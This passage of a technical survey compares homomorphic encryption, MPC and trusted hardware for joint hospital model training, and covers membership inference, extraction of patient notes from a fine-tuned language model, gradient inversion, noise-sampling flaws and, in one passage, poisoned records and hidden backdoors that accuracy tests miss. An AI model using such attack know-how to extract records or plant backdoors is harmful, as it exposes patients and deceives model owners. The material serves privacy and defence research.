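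Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that one way of binding attestation to a connection has failed, but the hardware's root of trust is intact. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, but the distinction is sound, and it means that software can fix the flaw. Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the quote after the connection is established and tying it to a secret that only the two ends share. One supplier, Privasys, switched to this approach in September 2026, when the draft still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another remedy, which attests the key material of each connection and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds, without changes to the application.

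Sardar and colleagues compare the score of 7.5 for their attack with lower scores for other attacks on TEEs and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links. The comparison is misleading for memory-bus attacks. *TEE.fail*, for example, has no score because the manufacturers consider physical attacks out of scope, but its effects are at least as serious.

### Old data and future attacks

The hospitals would not notice most of these failures, because a training run looks normal even if someone has stolen the HE key, pooled the MPC shares or forged a TEE quote. The main exceptions are failures caught by MPC protocols that check every message, or by comparing the outputs of two HE servers.

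The mechanisms differ in what an attacker can do with old data. An HE server can keep its ciphertexts for thirty years and decrypt them all if somebody then finds a practical attack on lattices. Switching to larger parameters would protect only new uploads. With two MPC servers, old data is protected once one operator deletes its shares, because the other's shares reveal nothing on their own. In a TEE, the records are readable only while the program is running, so a flaw discovered after the VM shuts down should not expose that run unless the attacker also gets a key to data that the hospitals left on disk.

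All three mechanisms also send data over networks, where an eavesdropper can record the traffic and try to decrypt it later. This risk grew in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the schemes. They said that the new post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat, but they brought forward the migration of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

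An eavesdropper who records a hospital's traffic to a TEE and can later break the connection's encryption would get everything the hospital sent, including the key to its records. With MPC, the eavesdropper would need recordings of the traffic to enough of the servers to combine the shares. With HE, the eavesdropper would get only data that is still encrypted. Hospitals whose records must stay secret for decades should therefore use post-quantum key exchange now, whichever mechanism they choose. Martin reports that about 70% of browser traffic to the network company Cloudflare already uses it, usually together with an older algorithm in case one of the two fails.

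| Mechanism | What must hold | Would the owners notice a failure? | Are old data at risk? | What helps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HE | Lattice problems stay hard | Only if the attacker reveals it | Yes, all stored ciphertexts | Larger parameters, for new data only |
| HE | Nobody steals or misuses the key | Probably not | Yes, all stored ciphertexts | A new key, for new data only |
| HE | Key holders add enough noise to shared results | No | Yes, all stored ciphertexts | More noise and a new key |
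| HE | The server does the agreed calculation | Only with proofs or a second server | Only if the owners decrypt a ciphertext that the server chose | Training again elsewhere |
| MPC | Too few operators and dealers collude | No | Yes, if they kept their shares | New operators, for new data only |
| MPC | Servers follow the protocol | Yes, if the protocol checks for cheating | Depends on the protocol | A protocol with checks |
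| TEE | The chip maker is honest and guards its keys | Probably not | Finished runs are mostly safe | New keys or another maker's chips |
| TEE | The chip and program have no exploitable leaks | Rarely | Finished runs are mostly safe | Usually a patch, or an oblivious program |
| TEE | Nobody tampers with the server's hardware | Probably not | Finished runs are mostly safe | New hardware; location checks reduce the risk |
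| TEE | The quote comes from the machine that receives the data | No | Only data sent over the false connection | A software update |
| All three | Network encryption lasts as long as the data must stay secret | No | Yes for TEEs and MPC, if someone recorded the traffic | Post-quantum key exchange, for new traffic only |

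## What can the finished model still reveal?

HE, MPC and TEEs all produce nearly the same weights as training on cleartext. The finished model therefore reveals about as much about the patients' records as one trained that way, even if nobody steals a key, the MPC operators never pool their shares and the chip has no flaws.

Even the hospitals' simple model can expose a patient. Suppose one column marks a rare disease, and the only patient with it is from hospital C. The column's weight starts at zero and, because the column is 0 for everyone else, changes only when that patient is in the batch, by −(η/B)(p − y). Since p lies between 0 and 1, the weight rises if the patient was readmitted and falls otherwise. Hospitals A and B know that none of their own patients has the disease. They can infer from a positive weight that C treated someone with it and, if there was only one such patient,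 that this patient was readmitted within thirty days.

### Testing whether a patient was in the data

An attacker with access only to a model's predictions can use membership inference to try to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This works because models often make slightly more confident predictions on records they were trained on. The attacker usually trains reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

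Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured this risk patient by patient on seven medical datasets. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. They then compared how confident the models were about a record when they had trained on it (mean μ₁, standard deviation s₁) and when they had not (μ₀ and s₀). They measured confidence as ln(p/(1 − p)), and the attack's success on that record is

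AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(s₁² + s₀²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty. If models typically give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with the record and 0.8 without it, and both standard deviations are 0.3, the AUC is 0.97.

The attacks did little better than guessing on average across all records, but for some patients they were almost always right. The risk grew with the size of the model. On a set of skin images, the attacks did not reach an AUC of 0.95 for any image with a network of 1.5 million parameters, but they did for about one in ten with a large pre-trained network. The dataset most similar to the hospitals' contains emergency department records, which the models use to predict whether a patient will be admitted. Patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as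 common among the most vulnerable 1% of its records as in the whole dataset.

The harm from revealing that someone's record was in the training data depends on what membership implies. A readmission model covers all kinds of patients, so membership shows only that someone stayed in one of three hospitals. If a model was trained only on cancer patients, membership reveals a diagnosis. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that attackers can rarely use membership to deduce a hidden attribute with certainty, but it accepts that membership in an addiction treatment dataset, for example, is sensitive in itself.

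Results for language models look more reassuring. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters. After a single pass over the training data, as is common for large models, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. When they trained a smaller model for two passes over half the data, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Fine-tuning on private records usually involves many more passes. VeilTune's film review run, for example, used the same 32 texts in all 150 steps. AUC is also an average, so it can hide the patients most at risk.

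### Records that a model repeats

In training-data extraction, an attacker gets the model to output its training records. Under a common definition, which *The mosaic memory of large language models* attributes to Carlini and colleagues, a passage is extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when given the text that came before it.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested what an attacker could extract with limited information about a patient. They continued training Qwen3.5-9B, a public language model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients from 192 family practices, then asked it to write notes about particular patients. When it was given only a patient's age, occupation and similar public facts, the model copied little from the real notes and disclosed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. When it was given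 the details in an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice), 95.9% of the notes it generated contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from that patient's real notes.

About a third of the generated notes mentioned abortion, and a similar share mentioned HIV. In those notes, the model distinguished patients who had the diagnosis from those who didn't with an AUC of 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. Both AUCs were about 0.3 lower for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, so age and sex alone do not explain the model's performance.

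These results are close to a worst case, because Ronaghi and colleagues chose only patients with sensitive diagnoses, left the names in the notes and trained for three passes. They also found that 36% of the copied tokens were standard phrases, such as lists of normal findings. But other models have the same problem. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals, and the models reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information.

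### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the result. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, often 10⁻⁵. Leaving δ aside, ε = 1 means that including a patient's record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. An attacker who initially gives the patient a 50% chance of being in the data can end up at most 73% sure. With ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, so the guarantee is very weak.

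Differential privacy can hinder real attacks even at settings too weak to give a meaningful formal guarantee. In *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026), which used genomic data, such a setting, ε = 200, lowered an attack's score from 53.4% to 38.4%.

The standard training method, DP-SGD, changes the gradient step in two ways. It first clips each patient's gradient g to a maximum length L:

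g ← g · min(1, L/‖g‖)

It then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation σL to every entry of the total. The patient from hospital C with x = (1, 0.6, −1.2) had the gradient (−0.5, −0.3, 0.6), which has length 0.84. With L = 0.5, clipping shortens it to (−0.30, −0.18, 0.36). With σ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is larger than the size of any of these entries. Someone who tries to read the label from the sign of the first entry, as in the earlier attack, now gets it wrong 27% of the time. In a batch of 1,024 patients, the same noise is small compared with the sum, so the model can still learn.

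Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so longer training needs more noise. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses noise on the average gradient proportional to √T/(εN), for T steps, N records and a privacy budget of ε. For the same T and ε, three equal-sized hospitals that train together therefore need only a third of the noise each would need alone.

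The definition protects individual records, but the hospitals want to protect whole patients. Knolle and colleagues found that, at ε = 1, attacks on a few patients with several records did better than the guarantee for a single record allows. Clipping all of a patient's records together fixes this. But a patient may have records at two hospitals, and nobody can see this under HE or MPC, so the hospitals would first have to match their patients privately.

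### Noise that nobody can subtract

Anyone who knows the noise can subtract it, so the privacy guarantee doesn't hold against whoever generated it. In a TEE, the program draws the noise inside the protected area and never releases it. The hospitals can check the clipping and noise code before they attest it. But the chip must supply good random numbers, and a fault like the one in AMD's Zen 5 processors could make the noise predictable.

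Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, use a TEE to let a company prove to a regulator that it really added the noise. Ordinary GPUs calculate and clip the gradients, while a TEE on the CPU adds the noise and recalculates randomly chosen steps to catch cheating. Training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary DP-SGD on GPUs, whereas training language models entirely inside the CPU's TEE was 8 to 9 times slower. The GPUs process the data unencrypted, so the hospitals couldn't use this design on a machine whose operator they don't trust.

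In MPC, each server can add its own share of the noise, but servers that collude can subtract theirs. If two servers each contribute half the variance, either one can remove its half. If each adds the full amount, enough noise remains after one server subtracts its own, but the standard deviation of the total noise is about 41% larger than necessary. A dealer could hand out shares of the noise instead, but the dealer would know the total.

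Alternatively, the servers can generate the noise jointly from shared random bits, so that none of them knows it. Many systems draw a standard random number this way and multiply it by the required scale. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (Fu and Wang, 2026) shows that this can destroy the protection. MPC works with whole numbers, so noise scaled by 3 is always a multiple of 3. Suppose the true total is 10 with a patient and 11 without, and the servers publish 16. The noise was either 6 or 5, and only 6 is a multiple of 3, so the patient was in the data. Fu and Wang simulated a published federated learning design and identified the right dataset every time when the scale was 2 or more.

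This flawed method is also slow. It took about 61 seconds to generate one normally distributed value between two parties on a WAN, so noise for the hospitals' 25 weights would take about 25 minutes per step if the servers drew the values one at a time. Fu and Wang's replacement draws whole-number noise directly and was 190 to 1,317 times faster, which would cut the 25 minutes to between about 1.2 and 8 seconds. The servers can prepare the noise in the offline phase because it doesn't depend on the records.

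Under HE, the hospitals can draw the noise themselves, encrypt it and send it with their records, and the server adds it to the encrypted gradients. To protect A's patients even if B and C subtract their noise, each hospital has to contribute the full amount. The total noise from three hospitals then has three times the required variance, or 1.7 times the standard deviation. The hospitals must also trust the server to add the noise, because HE does not verify the server's work.

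Clipping is harder under HE than adding noise, because it needs a comparison, a square root and a division for each patient. According to Zhou and colleagues, this raises the levels needed per step from about 8 to 24, twice as many as FELID's parameters leave after a bootstrap. They avoid clipping by adding a penalty that keeps the weights small, which limits how large any gradient can be. For a model that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, one step took 351 seconds instead of 1,814, with about 94% accuracy either way at ε = 1. Their proof covers models such as logistic regression but not neural networks.

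The hospitals can use a similar shortcut under MPC. The clipped line keeps p between 0 and 1, so if all 25 entries of a record lie between −1 and 1, its gradient can't be longer than 5. The servers can set the noise for that length and skip clipping gradients, but this adds more noise than a tighter limit would.

### The accuracy lost to noise

The loss of accuracy can be severe for a network trained from scratch. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 56.4% accuracy for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, while a network trained without privacy can exceed 95%. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) found that the starting weights matter a great deal for chest X-rays. The table gives scores out of 100 on two of that paper's five datasets.

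| Starting weights | Privacy | PadChest | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 73.7 | 64.9 |
| Random | ε ≤ 1 | 53.4 | 52.9 |
| Trained on everyday photographs (ImageNet) | ε ≤ 1 | 74.9 | 67.2 |
| Trained on similar medical images | ε ≤ 1 | 84.6 | 78.0 |

Private training from good starting weights beat non-private training from scratch. Non-private training from the same weights would probably score higher, so the table doesn't show how much performance private training loses in full. The images used to train the starting weights also need to be public or protected in some other way.

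Differential privacy harms model performance more when the dataset is small. In the genomic study, ε = 10 left the model largely useless. At a much larger scale, Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, entirely with differential privacy, but it still performs worse than comparable models trained without it.

### Records that nobody can inspect

Hiding the training data also hides any bad data in it. Hospital C could submit invented patients to spoil the model, or plant a backdoor, a pattern in the records that makes the model give an answer C has chosen. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) lists malicious data owners among the insiders that distributed training must guard against, and adds that honest participants with unusual data can look like attackers. For example, a children's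 hospital would stand out among three general hospitals, so a simple search for outliers might reject it.

Differential privacy limits the damage from false records because it caps the influence of each one. But the limit on their combined influence weakens quickly as their number grows. At ε = 1, ten false records can make an outcome up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely.

In a TEE, the program can run any check the hospitals agree on over the cleartext, such as looking for impossible ages or duplicate patients, and release only whether each hospital passed. It can also repeat the training, leaving out one hospital's records each time, to test whether the model gets better.

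MPC allows the same checks, but each comparison requires communication. To confirm that all 25 entries in each of 45,000 records lie between −1 and 1, the servers need 2.25 million comparisons. With function secret sharing, each server sends about 54 MB and needs roughly 2 GB of keys, about as much as for 25 passes of training. The check runs only once, and it also protects the shortcut that avoids clipping, since a single huge entry could otherwise break the limit on the gradient's length.

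Checks under HE are more restricted. Comparisons use many levels, and the server can't read the result, so it can't act on it. The server can still calculate simpler quantities, such as the average squared error of a model trained without C's records, and the hospitals can decrypt that number together. Under any of the three mechanisms, each hospital can also test the finished model on patient records it held back from training.

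Accuracy tests don't find backdoors, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until its trigger pattern appears in the input. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) says this of the cross-validation checks in Cerebro, an MPC system. Cerebro also has each party publish a cryptographic commitment to its data before training. If the model later misbehaves, the parties can use the commitment to check that the records someone presents are the ones committed to, and then examine them. A party can avoid this by claiming to have lost its data, because neither the commitment nor the MPC protocol can recover it.

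## Can the cost be cut by protecting less or by combining mechanisms?

HE and MPC slow training so much largely because they hide the model's weights as well as the records. If the hospitals share the weights with one another, each can train on its own patients' records in cleartext, and only the step that adds up their model updates needs protection. The hospitals can also combine mechanisms, using each for the work it handles best.

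### Training where the records are

In federated learning, a server sends the current weights to every hospital. Each hospital trains on its own records, and the server combines the results into new weights for the next round. In FedSGD, the simplest version, each hospital returns one gradient per round. The server adds G_A, G_B and G_C, so the model is the same as if the hospitals had pooled their records. In FedAvg, each hospital takes several steps before it returns the change in its weights, which saves communication but can lead to a somewhat different model.

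The hospitals can use the exact sigmoid and monitor the loss. Training runs at nearly full speed, but the method needs a horizontal split, because in a vertical split no hospital can compute a gradient alone.

### Reading records out of an update

Unprotected updates can expose the records used to compute them, as the hospitals' first training step showed. A neural network's updates can leak records in the same way. For each neuron in the first layer, the gradient has one entry per weight and one for the bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its sum. If the neuron uses ReLU and only one patient in the batch activates it, dividing the weight entries by the bias entry gives that patient's record.

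Suppose a neuron fires only for the patient with values (0.6, −1.2), and its gradient is (−0.3, 0.6) for the weights and −0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the patient's values. A second neuron fires for this patient and another one. Its gradient is (0, −0.09) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias, and dividing gives (0, −0.18), a blend of the two patients' values. But the server has the model, so it can calculate the first patient's contribution to the second neuron's gradient, which is (0.12, −0.24) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias. Subtracting this leaves (−0.12, 0.15) and 0.3, and dividing again gives the other patient's values, (−0.4, 0.5).

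In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) repeat this subtraction until no neuron isolates another record. They find each record's label by trying every label and keeping the one that fits the bias entry. A server that only watched recovered 94% to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, and a complete batch of 64 tabular records. A server that altered the biases before sending out the model recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred records on many datasets. The tests used a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons, with random starting weights for the server that only watched. They covered a single FedSGD round, so the results may not carry over to later rounds or to FedAvg.

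Other researchers find the danger smaller. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that guess an image, calculate the gradient it would produce and adjust the guess until the gradients match. These attacks mostly failed against modern image classifiers, even with one image per batch and known labels. Of the five ImageNet models they show, only Swin-T let the attack recover recognisable structure. They did not test servers that tamper with the model or attackers who have learned what typical images look like. Most of the team works for Scaleout Systems, which makes federated learning software.

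The two results are compatible because they concern different attacks and networks. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack needs a first layer in which every neuron receives the whole input, which is usually present in networks for patient tables but not in image classifiers. The hospitals' logistic regression is harder to invert because it has no separate neurons and a single gradient holds only 25 numbers for a whole batch. However, an attacker can collect many gradients over many rounds, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists leakage that accumulates over rounds among the newer attacks.

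Valadi and colleagues describe a real Swedish pilot, very similar to the hospitals' project, in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The pilot was not extended because the Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the weights each provider shared might contain sensitive information that the other could extract. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning when organisations assess the specific risks.

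### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single update. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, do this with masks. Each pair of participants u and v agrees on a random number s. The first adds it to its update x and the second subtracts it, so participant u sends

y_u = x_u + Σ_{v>u} s_{u,v} − Σ_{v<u} s_{v,u} (mod R)

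Suppose one entry of the update is 12 for hospital A, 30 for B and 5 for C, and R is 100.

| | A | B | C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 12 | 30 | 5 | 47 |
| Mask of A and B | +71 | −71 | | 0 |
| Mask of A and C | +48 | | −48 | 0 |
| Mask of B and C | | +86 | −86 | 0 |
| Sent to the server | 31 | 45 | 71 | 47 |

The server gets the correct total, 47. If it colludes with A, it can remove A's masks, but the mask that B and C share still hides their separate updates. The masks add little traffic because each pair agrees on a short seed, which both participants expand into as many random numbers as the update needs. With 1,024 participants and updates of about a million 16-bit numbers, the protocol sends 1.73 times as much data as sending the updates unmasked.

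Most of the protocol deals with participants who go offline. If C does so before sending anything, the total from A and B is 76, which still includes C's masks, 48 + 86 = 134. To remove them, the server needs C's masking key, so C gives the others Shamir shares of it beforehand. A dishonest server could then claim that C is offline, collect the shares and unmask the 71 that C did send. Each participant therefore adds a second mask of its own and distributes shares of that too. The others release shares of either the key or the second mask, but never both. *FederBoost* (2020) drops most of these steps by assuming that large organisations stay online. Three hospitals could do the same and repeat the round, with fresh masks, if a connection fails.

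### Adding the updates under each mechanism

Masking is a light form of MPC, and its overhead is small. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, Rajabi and Toorani (2026) simulated ten hospitals training a network with 60,034 weights to recognise abnormal brain recordings. Over 100 rounds, adding the updates took 8.7 seconds with masks and 0.19 seconds without. The protocol sent 248 MB in total, or at most about 310 KB per hospital per round, compared with 240 KB for an unmasked update of 32-bit numbers. Safeguards against a malicious server raised the time to 26 seconds but barely changed the traffic.

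The whole run took 56% longer with masks, an increase too large to come from the 8.7 seconds alone. Even the local training took longer, although the calculation was the same, so part of the difference probably comes from the simulation, which ran on one computer.

Larger groups need a more efficient protocol than the original, in which every participant shares a mask with every other. *DisAgg* (2026) describes the usual remedy, SecAgg+, in which each participant shares masks with only a limited number of neighbours. With 70 hospitals, Rajabi and Toorani's version of this approach took 49 seconds over 100 rounds, compared with 814 seconds for the original.

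HE can also add the updates without its usual difficulties, because adding uses no levels and the server never needs to bootstrap. Its drawback here is the size of the ciphertexts. *DictPFL* (Xue, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that encryption makes the updates ten to a thousand times larger. *Flamingo* (2023) raises the same objection to schemes in which the participants hold the key jointly, since they must encrypt and then jointly decrypt very long lists of numbers.

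Encrypting only the most sensitive part of each update can still leak data. When FedML-HE left 30% of the gradient entries in cleartext, attackers could reconstruct images with up to 23% similarity to the originals. *DictPFL* instead writes each weight matrix as W₀ + D·T, and the hospitals train only the small table T while W₀ and D stay fixed. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix and a table with four rows, they encrypt 3,072 numbers instead of 589,824. They also skip entries whose gradients have stayed small for several rounds. Training took less than twice as long as unprotected federated learning and was 28 to 65 times faster than encrypting the full update. However, all participants share one secret key, so any participant that colludes with the server can decrypt everyone's updates. A threshold key would prevent this but add decryption messages in every round.

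In a TEE, the program decrypts the updates, adds them and encrypts the result. A slowdown of 20% to 100%, as with other work on protected processors, would increase Rajabi and Toorani's 0.19 seconds to at most about 0.4 seconds.

| Method | Time to protect the sum | Who can read one hospital's update? |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | 8.7 s over 100 rounds, against 0.19 s unprotected (Rajabi and Toorani) | All the other hospitals together |
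| HE | Whole run under twice the unprotected time (*DictPFL*) | The server and any one key holder together |
| TEE | At most about 0.4 s over 100 rounds (estimate) | Anyone who breaks the chip's protection, or all the other hospitals together |

### What the participants still see

Every hospital receives the new weights in every round and can work out the total update from them. A and B together can therefore still subtract their own updates from the total to get C's, whichever mechanism did the adding. With two participants, as in the Swedish pilot, each can get the other's update this way on its own, so secure aggregation hides nothing between them.

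The total can also leak records directly. In FedSGD, the sum of three gradients is the gradient of one batch three times as large. If each hospital uses 32 patients, the total covers 96, within the batch size that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack recovered almost completely. The attacker wouldn't know which hospital each record came from, but A and B would recognise their own. Secure aggregation protects small groups poorly unless the hospitals use large batches or add the noise that differential privacy requires.

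### Freezing a public model

If the hospitals fine-tune a public language model, they can leave most of it unprotected even when they want to hide what they train. LoRA leaves each public weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices, A and B, so a layer that used to calculate hW now calculates hW + hAB. Because W is frozen, VeilTune's data owner can run the first blocks in cleartext, and most of the protected products need no communication. HE servers can also multiply by W without the slower products of two ciphertexts. Training needs no backward pass through the blocks before the first adapted one, and VeilTune's optimiser updates about 131,000 weights instead of roughly 355 million.

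Training only an adapter (the LoRA matrices) also shrinks the updates in federated learning, from 1.4 gigabytes to half a megabyte for an adapter of 131,000 numbers. Adding the masked adapters together should therefore take about as long per round as in Rajabi and Toorani's experiment, within a factor of two or three. Each hospital would see the adapter in every round and would need its own GPU. VeilTune is far slower because it hides the adapter from the data owner throughout training.

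The data owner can't safely reduce overhead further by sending the output of its blocks in cleartext. In split learning, the owner does send this output, running the first layers itself while a server runs most of the rest. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Mixology*, list several attacks that reconstruct texts from the layer outputs the owner sends, from the gradients, or from both. They propose mixing each text's representation with those of other texts, which resisted the four attacks they tried. They consider encrypting the exchanged values with HE still impractical for large language models. VeilTune avoids the leakage from cleartext outputs because its data owner sends only secret shares.

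### Copying an adapter from intermediate values

Earlier fine-tuning protocols saved work by letting the data owner see some intermediate results. This doesn't put the records at risk, because the data owner already has them, but a company that supplies the adapter may want to keep it secret. Xie and colleagues, who designed VeilTune, showed that the data owner can copy the adapter.

Researchers attacked three protocols. SAP uses split learning and shows the data owner the hidden representations, which are the lists of numbers that the last adapted block produces for each text. PrivTuner uses HE and SecP-Tuning uses MPC, and both show only logits, the scores for each possible answer. The data owner takes an adapter of the same shape and adjusts it until its outputs match the ones the protocol revealed. The data owner can also add 512 public sentences to a batch to get more outputs. Adding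 them counts as semi-honest behavior because the protocol lets each party choose its inputs.

Xie and colleagues measured how often the copy and the original gave the same answer on test texts. Two decent models often agree anyway, so they used a model that the data owner trained alone on its own examples as a baseline. The table shows the results after a single training step with 32 private texts, on the SST-2 film reviews and on RTE, which is harder.

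| Protocol and what the data owner sees | SST-2, own model | SST-2, copy | RTE, own model | RTE, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP, hidden representations | 90.6% | 99.2% | 72.4% | 93.0% |
| PrivTuner, logits | 90.6% | 93.2% | 72.4% | 66.7% |
| PrivTuner, logits and extra sentences | 90.6% | 97.8% | 72.4% | 87.8% |
| SecP-Tuning, logits | 88.1% | 91.0% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| SecP-Tuning, logits and extra sentences | 88.1% | 94.3% | 72.0% | 82.9% |

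Hidden representations reveal so much because they contain so many numbers. A batch of 32 film reviews has about 540 tokens with 1,024 numbers each, which gives more than half a million numbers for determining 131,000 unknown weights. The same batch yields only 64 logits, two per review. Without extra sentences, the copies made from logits were only slightly better than the data owner's own model on SST-2, and worse on RTE. The 94% agreement for SecP-Tuning is less striking than it sounds, because the data owner's own model already agreed 88% of the time. Seeing a hundred steps instead of one added at most 2.5 points, so a protocol can't prevent copying by revealing results less often.

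The protocols' security proofs remain correct despite the attack. They guarantee that a party learns nothing beyond its permitted outputs, but those outputs include the logits or representations, so the proofs don't protect the adapter from someone who is allowed to see them. The attack also doesn't expose the data owner's records to the company.

Xie and colleagues also changed SecP-Tuning before attacking it. The original trains a prompt that belongs to the data owner, so they replaced the prompt with an adapter that belongs to the company. Their result is a warning about using the design to train a company's adapter, and it doesn't show that the original leaks anything it was meant to hide. The attack is less of a concern for the three hospitals, because they all receive the finished model anyway.

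### HE for the matrix products, MPC for the rest

A combined protocol computes the matrix products under HE and the activations, which HE can only approximate, under MPC. Suppose server Q knows a weight, 3, and servers P and Q hold 62 and 45 as shares of x = 7 modulo 100. P encrypts 62 under its own key and sends the ciphertext to Q. Q multiplies it by 3, adds 3 × 45 and subtracts a random number, say 50. P decrypts the result and gets 71, and Q keeps 50. These are shares of the product, 21, and the servers can apply ReLU to them under MPC.

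Each ciphertext is used for only one product, so the servers need neither bootstrapping nor a dealer's triples for the matrix products. But the privacy of the records then depends on two assumptions, that the two servers don't pool their shares and that no one breaks the encryption.

Xie and colleagues describe many protocols that combine HE and MPC to make predictions with language models, but note that the protocols' approximations don't suit the very large and very small values that occur in training. Combined training exists for smaller networks. SecureML (2017) could use HE to prepare the multiplication triples for training. Pencil (2024) trains a model between the model's owner and one data owner at a time, using HE for the matrix products and MPC for the activations. The hospitals could take turns as the data owner, and because each would be one of the two parties, it wouldn't have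 to trust two outside servers not to collude.

### A TEE as the dealer

Function secret sharing makes comparisons fast, but the dealer has to deliver enormous numbers of single-use keys. Xue and colleagues' October 2026 paper on trusted hardware for this method puts a small protected module next to the GPU in each server. The modules attest to each other, agree on a secret and generate the keys locally. For one BERT-Base prediction with protection against cheating servers, this cuts the material sent from 37.6 GB to under 1 MB, and the time on a LAN from 43.9 seconds to 3.8. These figures are modelled, and nearly all the time saved is delivery time.

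This speed requires trusting the modules completely. Each module has both the masks and the masked values, so anyone who breaks into one can read the data. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that function secret sharing then adds no formal confidentiality over calculating the result directly inside the module, which in their model was just as fast. A dealer TEE on a third company's machine would be safer because it would have the masks but not the masked values, so an attacker would also need access to one of the servers. But the keys would again have to be sent between machines.

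Any dealer in a TEE must also guard against rewinding, which *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lists among the main weaknesses of TEEs. An operator who resets the dealer to an earlier state could make it issue the same mask twice, which would expose the difference between the two secrets the mask hides.

Xue and colleagues' design covers predictions and private database lookups, not training. It should also help in training, though the gain depends on the protocol. The keys make up about 85% of all the data in the hospitals' logistic regression, but the dealer's material makes up only about a fifth in VeilTune, so a local dealer would save much less there.

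### Masked products on an ordinary GPU

Before protected GPUs existed, researchers looked for ways to let a TEE on a processor use an ordinary GPU safely. In Slalom (2019), the TEE hides each input by adding a random number before sending it to the GPU. For example, working modulo 100, to multiply x = 7 by a weight of 3, the TEE picks r = 62 and sends 69. The GPU multiplies 69 by 3 and returns the result. The TEE then subtracts 3 × 62, which it calculated beforehand, and gets 21. It can also catch wrong results from the GPU by quickly checking a large matrix product against a random vector.

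Slalom works only for predictions. Preparing 3 × 62 takes as much arithmetic as the product itself, which is acceptable if the TEE can do it in advance. In training, the weights change at every step, so the TEE can't do this. Slalom also exposes the weights to the GPU.

Goten (2021) solved both problems by splitting the masked values among servers that must not collude, so it depends on both the chip's protection and separate operators. It trained an image network about eight times faster than a processor TEE alone. Protected GPUs have only a modest slowdown, which has removed most of the reason for such designs. They still suit organisations that own many older GPUs or don't want to rely on the GPU maker's attestation.

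### MPC across different makers' chips

The hospitals could also run each MPC server inside a TEE, for example one on an Intel chip and the other on an AMD chip. Even if the two operators colluded, an attacker would have to defeat the protections on both chips to combine the shares. Attestation also lets each side check that the other is running the agreed program, which reduces the need for protocols that detect cheating servers but roughly double the work. CrypTFlow (2020) used hardware in this way to protect a semi-honest MPC protocol against malicious parties, but only for prediction rather than training.

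The largest saving could come from placing the servers close together. If two different chips count as two separate parties, one cloud company can host both servers in the same building, where a VeilTune step runs about eleven times faster than on a WAN. The separation between the parties then depends entirely on the hardware, because the company controls both machines. It could attach a device to the memory of each, as in the TEE.fail attack, which worked on both Intel and AMD machines. If both servers used NVIDIA GPUs, they would also depend on the same GPU maker, even with different processors.

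Running MPC servers inside TEEs under separate operators takes more time but adds no new way to read the records, provided that the MPC protocol would be safe without the TEEs. Existing training systems such as CrypTen and Falcon could in principle run this way with few changes, because a confidential VM runs ordinary programs. Their published speeds were measured without TEEs. The TEEs should add little delay on a WAN, where the servers mostly wait for the network, and more on a fast LAN, where encrypting the traffic to a GPU takes up a larger share of each step.

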